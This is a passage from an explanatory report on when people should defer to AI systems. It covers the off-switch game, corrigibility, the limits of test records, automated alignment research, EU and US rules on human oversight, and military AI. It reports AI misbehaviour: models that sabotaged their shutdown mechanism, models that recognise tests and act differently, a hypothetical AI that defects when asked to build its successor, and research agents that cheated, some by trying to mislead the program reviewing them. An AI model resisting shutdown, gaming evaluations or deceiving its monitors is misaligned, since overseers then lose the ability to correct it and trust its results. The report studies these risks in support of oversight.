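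A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS ordered its crew to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS ordered a descent. The controller didn't know about either order and repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and hit each other. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

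The written guidance for pilots had not made clear whether TCAS or the controller took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Controllers who learn that a crew is responding to TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's path until the encounter is over.

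For the single task of avoiding a mid-air collision, pilots defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS. It has up-to-date information about the other aircraft, and there is no time to check its order. The rule also works only if everyone follows it. A pilot may have good reasons to doubt an order, but the other crew is already acting on the matching one, so departing from it can cause a collision. People still decide when pilots defer to the machine, because regulators made the rule in advance and can change it.

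The answer doesn't carry over easily to the AI copilot in the book. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS line by line for one narrow job, and they could test it on a great many simulated encounters. Its instructions cover only climbing and descending, and it can't discover new ways to keep aircraft apart.

### A machine with a reason to give way

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would do better to defer to people and leave its off switch alone. A machine with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stop people switching it off, since, as the paper quotes Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

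Their game has one robot and one person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. Its "beliefs" are probabilities it uses in its calculations. It has a possible action and three choices: take the action at once, bypassing her control; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, the three choices have these average values:

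- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot does best to wait for a person's decision if she never makes mistakes and the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. Waiting is best because she will stop the action exactly when it is bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting, and her decision gives it information about what she wants, which can't make a rational decision worse.

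Now suppose she errs with probability *q*, so she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth:

$$0.6(1-q)\times 10 - 0.4q \times 10 = 6 - 10q$$

The value of waiting drops below 2, the value of acting at once, when *q* exceeds 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*q*, so acting is better once she errs more than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the human check is useful, and the robot should wait, only if she is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess.

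The size of the possible harm changes the answer a great deal:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Waiting stops paying when she errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10 | −10 | 40% of the time |
| 95% | +10 | −10 | 5% of the time |
| 95% | +10 | −100 | 34% of the time |
| 99% | +10 | −100 | 9% of the time |

Even a confident robot therefore has a reason to ask a fairly unreliable person before it does something that could go very badly.

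People also tend to make more mistakes when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a formula for the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The constant β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. If β is 5, she makes the wrong decision about 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth only +1 or −1.

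If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The term with σ² grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value. The other term, in which *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, is the loss the robot would expect if she did so at random. If her decisions had nothing to do with the action's value, only that loss would remain, and the robot would do better to decide for itself.

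### How that reason can disappear

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the same calculation also lets a confident machine ignore a competent adult, even when the machine is wrong.

Suppose a robot puts the chance that an action is good at 95% when the evidence supports only 60%, and the person overseeing it errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting for the person to decide is worth 8.5, so it acts. With the correct probability of 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.

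Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations with a range of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. As it learned more about what the person wanted, it would have less to gain from asking her.

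Another assumption is that the person knows what the action is worth. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the game starts with Nature drawing the action's value, which the person knows and the robot does not. This describes somebody choosing dinner quite well, but not a programmer who approves a command she doesn't understand. People will make more mistakes about a machine's plans as those plans get harder to follow. In this model, such mistakes weaken the machine's incentive to consult people, so it can have less reason to accept oversight when people most need it.

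In practice, developers train a language model rather than writing into it a goal of serving people and an accurate measure of its own uncertainty. Training can produce a different aim, as it did in the agent that ran past the coin.

One response is to design the machine to defer to people whatever it calculates. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 to adjust a machine's goal so that it would be indifferent to whether people switched it off. Such a machine would have nothing to gain by resisting, even if it was very confident and considered people foolish.

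But an indifferent machine has no reason to protect the switch either, or to report a fault if the switch broke. A robot in the off-switch game would report the fault, as long as it was uncertain enough about what the person wanted and rated the person's judgement highly enough.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt says he wants AI systems to accept shutdown and modification through an official channel, without obstructing it in any way. An official channel limits who can use the switch, so a toddler could not shut the system down. But it doesn't ensure that training will produce this behaviour, as shown by the models that sabotaged their shutdown mechanism.

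It is easier to defend building a machine to obey every order to stop than every order to act. Stopping usually means losing some benefit, whereas a machine that obeys every order to act will do whatever harm the person asks for. But stopping isn't always safe, for example when a car is on a motorway, so designers also need to decide what a safe stop would be.

### Following an expert one cannot check

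People constantly defer to experts whose work they can't check. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that this is reasonable when people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. The authority's belief then replaces their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. For example, a patient who accepts a cardiologist's reading of a scan doesn't average it with her own impression.

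Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that if an expert's word replaces all of a person's own reasons, that person has no grounds for rejecting an outrageous claim from the expert. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions may be very strong evidence but still count alongside everything else a person knows. Defenders of Zagzebski's view can reply that people may still use their own reasons to judge whether somebody is an authority.

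Lackey's objection has particular force with AI, because a system that is usually better than people can make mistakes that no human expert would make. A nurse who can't check how a program calculated a dose can still see that it is a hundred times the usual amount. The TCAS rule makes a similar exception by letting pilots disobey an order that would endanger the aircraft. Such exceptions have to stay narrow, though, because a nurse who overrules the program whenever a dose looks slightly odd may introduce more errors than she corrects.

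Zagzebski's condition still requires evidence that the authority is more reliable. In a 2001 essay on how laypeople can choose between experts, Alvin Goldman suggested looking at the quality of their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Some of these work badly for language models. A model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, and agreement among ten copies of one model is little more evidence than a single copy's answer. Anyone deciding whether to defer to a model therefore has to rely heavily on its track record.

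### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *r* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

$$(1-r)^{3000}$$

A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. By the usual 95% standard, passing them all rules out failure rates above about 0.1%, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.1%, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

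A failure rate of at most 0.1% may be good enough. If people doing the same job fail 1% of the time and their failures do as much harm, the machine has the better record. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, 3,000 tests are far too few.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in use. If the 3,000 tests are small variations on 30 basic cases, and the system handles all variations of a case alike, they provide little more information than 30 tests, and the limit is nearly 10%.

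Emergent behaviour makes a fair sample harder to get, because testers don't know which differences between situations matter. Suppose a system never fails in the 99% of uses that its tests cover, but fails a fifth of the time in the other 1%. It will pass every test and still fail 2,000 times in a million uses. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes behaved much like this.

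A track record also applies only to the system that earned it and the conditions it worked in. A larger successor may have abilities that the old tests didn't cover, and a clean record from working alone doesn't show how an agent will behave among 700 others.

### When the machine can recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so even a carefully chosen sample can mislead. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose to the model being tested. They add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information may leak through channels a human reviewer would not think to check.

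Greenblatt distinguishes models that deliberately fake good behaviour from models that act differently because a situation looks like a test. Either kind would make the test record unreliable. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. Testers can't make this correction because they don't know what share of the tests the model recognises. If it recognises all of them, the record provides no direct evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

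A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it takes a real situation for an exercise, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's security tests, it may do things it would otherwise have avoided.

Testers can make tests look more like ordinary use, or build up a record from real use in which mistakes do little harm and can be undone. But some jobs have no low-stakes version. In an online discussion, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one contributor imagines an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when people ask it to create its successor. Its record would be spotless until then. The contributor thinks people might be able to detect such a plan, which would require evidence from inside the model as well as its record.

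### Handing over the research on safety

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. When AI does this research, deciding whether to defer to it is especially hard, because people would be relying on machines to judge whether other machines are trustworthy.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks people should try very hard to do it. He worries that AI will soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and that safety research will fall behind if it depends on slow and scarce human researchers. He sets three conditions:

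- Evaluation: people must be able to tell good research from bad, including research that they can't test by experiment or check by formal proof.
- Scheming: the AI systems must not be secretly undermining the work, or people must be able to get good and safe research from them even if they would like to undermine it.
- Resources: developers must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

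The evaluation condition is easier to meet for some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work, because scientists have a good record of judging experiments. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, which people mostly have to judge by thinking it through. He proposes automating experimental work first and using it to find better ways to judge conceptual work.

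He also distinguishes AI that does research as well as the best human experts from what he calls "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the research is safe or good. AI could reach expert level while people still supervise it. In this report's terms, that would be partnership, and hand-off would be deference.

Greenblatt's essay discusses deferring to AI systems, by which he means letting them do almost all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He requires that they are not scheming, that they remain open to correction and shutdown, and that they do good work even on vague problems where nobody can check the result. Roughly, he wants the arrangement to be as acceptable as having a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers do the job. He would hand the work to systems only slightly more capable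 than it requires, because more capable ones may be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

Greenblatt hopes the first systems, even if imperfect, would be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, which would in turn improve the next generation. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over competitors and other dangers, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks at over 90%. But he also says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that more time would be much better. He mostly assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently when tested, so the 90% is not the chance that the whole plan would work.

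Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that the plan could fail even if no system is scheming. People can't release a powerful AI to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. If developers train AI systems to do this research by rewarding judgements that people approve of, training will favour work that looks right to people, and the errors that survive will tend to be those that people miss. Physicists who believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light, eventually corrected themselves through further experiments, but a developer who wrongly believed that a dangerous model was safe might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

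Errors can also arise when researchers combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, and each halves the odds that it is. If the papers were independent, they would lower the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and are worthless if that theory is false. If there is still a 10% chance that it is false, the probability of scheming is about 5%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption, because they have the same training.

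A LessWrong commenter replying to Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that safety research may be harder to automate than capability research, however much effort people put into it. The commenter reasoned that developers can measure progress in capability by revenue, for example, and try again after failures, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may not allow a second attempt. Carlsmith thinks evaluation may be harder for conceptual safety research, but he expects automated experiments to narrow the gap.

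### What the automated researchers did

Anthropic researchers tested the more measurable part of the job in August 2026. An earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The August paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

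For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small public model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. The model was then trained with that method for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.

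Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined the results of three to five tests using the geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any one test. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional test was completely hidden from them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

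The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten kinds of behaviour. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

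That contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is exaggerated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which score well by luck. Agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, which is a more informative result. They may not need such guidance on problems like these.

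Another trial was closer to what Greenblatt has in mind. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The safeguards had gaps. Instruction-following got worse in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported as their best came from cheating.

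The agents, the reviewing program and the final review of suspected cheating all ran on Opus 4.8. If the model has a blind spot, the agents and their reviewers may share it, which is the kind of hidden connection that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The 39 cases therefore include only cheating that Opus 4.8 could recognise, and there may have been more.

People gave the agents much freedom to search for methods, but decided which behaviour was bad and how to measure it. They could then test a method without following the reasoning behind it. The case for deference here is fairly strong, as it is for TCAS, because the task is narrow and people can measure the results. The experiment doesn't show that agents can judge whether a new and more powerful model is safe. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that some dangerous behaviour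 may have no test yet.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to gather evidence about judgement. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' answers with the human ones. One team could also plant errors in a set of research papers for another team to look for with AI help. Both methods would start to build a track record for judgement, but only on questions people have already answered and errors somebody knew how to plant.

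## Who has the authority to decide?

A patient whose hospital uses an AI program to read scans probably had no say in that choice, but several other parties did. Legislators could have banned this use. The developer could have forbidden it by contract or trained the model to refuse, and the hospital could have declined to buy the program. The radiologist can reject a single reading but may have no right to stop using the program.

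The patient has the least power. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. European data-protection authorities say a token human signature doesn't get around this right, but a patient would find it hard to prove that a signature was only a token.

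### Uses and models the EU can stop

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) takes some allocation decisions out of everyone else's hands. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
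- predicting from profiling or personality alone that someone will commit a crime
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build face-recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live face recognition by police in public places, apart from exceptions such as searching for a missing person

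According to The National Law Review, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus extended the bans to AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

An employer can't defend a banned program by showing that it reads workers' emotions accurately. For the uses of AI it bans, the EU has rejected the rule that a task should go to whichever does it better, human or machine.

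The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets their developers show that they comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also decide for themselves, in advance, how much risk is acceptable, and hold back or withdraw a model that exceeds that limit.

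Meta refused to sign the code, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is useful against emergent behaviour because the Commission can use it after a problem appears. It is much less useful once people are running downloaded copies of a model on their own computers.

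### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act permits other risky uses only if people can oversee them. It treats an AI system as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, or if it is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts. The rule on human oversight is in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text.

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Paragraph 2 requires this oversight to aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider, which develops or sells the system, can build in the necessary measures or specify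 them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

Paragraph 4 concerns the person who does the overseeing. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables her to:

- (a) understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it, including for faults and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
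- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

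Clause (a) is demanding, because even developers don't know everything a large model can do. An overseer can realistically learn about the failures others have already found and watch for new ones. Clause (d) gives her control over the case in front of her, but the deployer still decides whether the system handles future cases. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors she must catch.

None of this binds anyone yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

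### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks rules of this sort can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms.

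Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that wrongly accuses some claimants of fraud. Critics object, and the office replies that an official will review every accusation. This promise satisfies the rule requiring human review, so the program goes ahead. If the official has two minutes per case and misses most of the errors, claimants are little safer, but the office can now blame the official, who didn't choose the program and can't change it.

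The medical trials give Green's first claim some support. Under clause (b), overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, but in the trial in Pakistan even physicians trained to use AI critically did worse when its advice was flawed.

The reply is that organisations can design oversight properly and test whether it works. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has a guideline on Article 14 of the EU AI Act to help them. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website, distinguishes recording that oversight took place from showing how it was carried out for a particular decision. If a clinician overrides a model, the hospital should be able to show six months later what she saw and which version she was using. These records would show whether she had the information she needed, but the hospital would have to plant errors to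 find out whether she catches them.

Swedish breast screening shows that a well-designed division of work can succeed, so Green's first claim is too pessimistic if it means that oversight can't work at all. But his proposal doesn't depend on such a strong claim. He proposes that a public body should first justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and submit both to democratic review, which a tested system of oversight could pass.

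The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could interpret that as requiring measured results. If regulators instead accept a job description for the overseer and a stop button, Green's objection still applies.

### What US states can forbid or find out

Laws in the United States mostly give officials and the public information about AI systems rather than power over them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with enormous amounts of computation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Two Illinois laws cover particular uses of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026, but it is not legally binding.

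| Instrument | Can anyone forbid a use? | Can anyone order a halt? | Who learns what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | No | It gives no official that power | The public sees large developers' safety plans; the state receives reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | It gives no official that power | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
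| Illinois' therapy law (2025) | Yes: it bans AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions | The state can fine violators | The state can investigate complaints |
| Illinois' employment law (2026) | Only uses that discriminate | Workers can bring a complaint | Employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion |
| White House accord | No | No | An outside auditor and a committee of each company's board |

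The California law does limit developers indirectly, by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety plan. A company that promises to stop at a certain level of danger therefore has a legal reason to keep its word, but the fines also give companies a reason to promise little. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law leaves it out.

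Illinois' therapy law is narrower but stronger, because it settles for the whole state whether people or AI should provide therapy. Legislators could write it fairly easily because they knew which task they wanted to keep for people. They can't name the task in advance when nobody has foreseen the ability, which is one reason to require incident reports.

The federal government may also challenge the state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. He has since softened his language a little, telling Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*.

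### The dispute over Claude

No statute settles whether a developer may forbid a lawful military use of its model. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over this question in 2026. The department had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

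Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeal court's opinion:

- January: Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term.
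- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- 6 March: the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government initially went much further than removing Claude from military systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

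Anthropic did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Claude was used extensively for tasks such as intelligence analysis. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that current models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also argued that the law had not kept up with what AI can do with scattered personal data, so requiring surveillance to be lawful was too weak a limit.

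The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be certain the technology will work.

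Two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court found the designation unlawful under a statute that requires the supplier to have a bad motive. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the department under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its conduct was what mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought this statute also required malicious intent, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

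The majority pointed to two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said of a possible operation that it would break the company's terms. The judges accepted that lives could be at risk if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei thought such unreliability was a reason not to let the model control weapons, while the judges thought it meant the government could reasonably distrust the model's supplier.

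If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a task, the refusal may surprise a commander but not the company, and clear documentation would reduce the problem. Emergent behaviour may surprise both the commander and the company. A contract that allows every lawful use removes the company's legal objection, but it doesn't make the model more predictable.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

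For now, the department may exclude Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude or require Anthropic to permit the two uses. Developers can still refuse a use, but the military can drop them for it, so a refusal keeps AI out of a task only if other suppliers also refuse.

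### Commanders and swarms

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is the defence department's own Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests.

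A directive is easier to change than a statute, because the department that must follow it can also rewrite it. Frudd reports that Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June intended to preserve human judgement and accountability, but Congress has not passed them.

Swarms of drones make human judgement harder to exercise, as Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*. Drones that coordinate may each behave less predictably while the swarm becomes more reliable at its task. Such a swarm is also harder to defend against.

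Suppose a swarm destroys a radar station in 980 of 1,000 simulated attacks, taking a different route each time, and in ten of the attacks one drone hits a bus. The swarm is 98% reliable by the usual measure of military success. A commander also needs to know how often it hits a bus, because the laws of war require her to weigh the civilian harm she expects against the military advantage. Testers will have that figure only if they recorded hits on civilian vehicles.

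If a commander knows the risk of attacking with a drone swarm and launches it anyway, she can answer for that choice. It is much less clear how she can answer for behaviour that neither she, the designers nor the testers predicted, perhaps because the enemy jammed the drones' signals in a way nobody had simulated. She could still be at fault for launching the swarm in conditions it wasn't tested for, and the officials who approved it would share the blame if they had accepted poor tests. But if everyone took reasonable care, only the state that chose to use such weapons may be left to hold responsible.

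Trusilo recommends that armed forces specify how much unpredictability they will tolerate and whether they measure it in a single drone or the whole swarm. This would at least force somebody to make the allocation decision openly before a battle.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Limits on military AI are easier to accept if a rival accepts them too. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and it leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings a leader would base that decision on.

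In September 2026, during Xi's visit to the United States, China and the US agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's commerce ministry says in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that a first AI discussion had already taken place during that month's trade talks.

The main result since then is an unwritten understanding. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no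 details.

China's public account is vaguer. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" and later says that no major military operation should start without a person involved. A general who launches a swarm and lets it choose its own targets would satisfy the second version but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would check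 compliance.

The incident channel seems to have made little progress. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent still described it as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

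## Do people in fact keep the choice?

A commander may have the authority to call off a swarm of drones but be unable to reach it before it strikes. In a hospital or a bank, too, someone may have authority over a decision but be unable to exercise it. A person can use her authority only if she knows there is something to decide, has time to decide it, and has a workable alternative. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, warns that somebody overseeing a system she can't understand may "remain legally responsible while exercising little substantive control".

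### How the choice can slip away

People can lose the choice without anyone giving it up, for example through competition. Suppose firms that check everything their AI systems do hold 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while firms that let their systems run unchecked hold 10% and grow by 15%. After 25 years the second group has just over half the market, so most customers deal with unchecked systems even though no firm has changed its policy and nobody chose that outcome.

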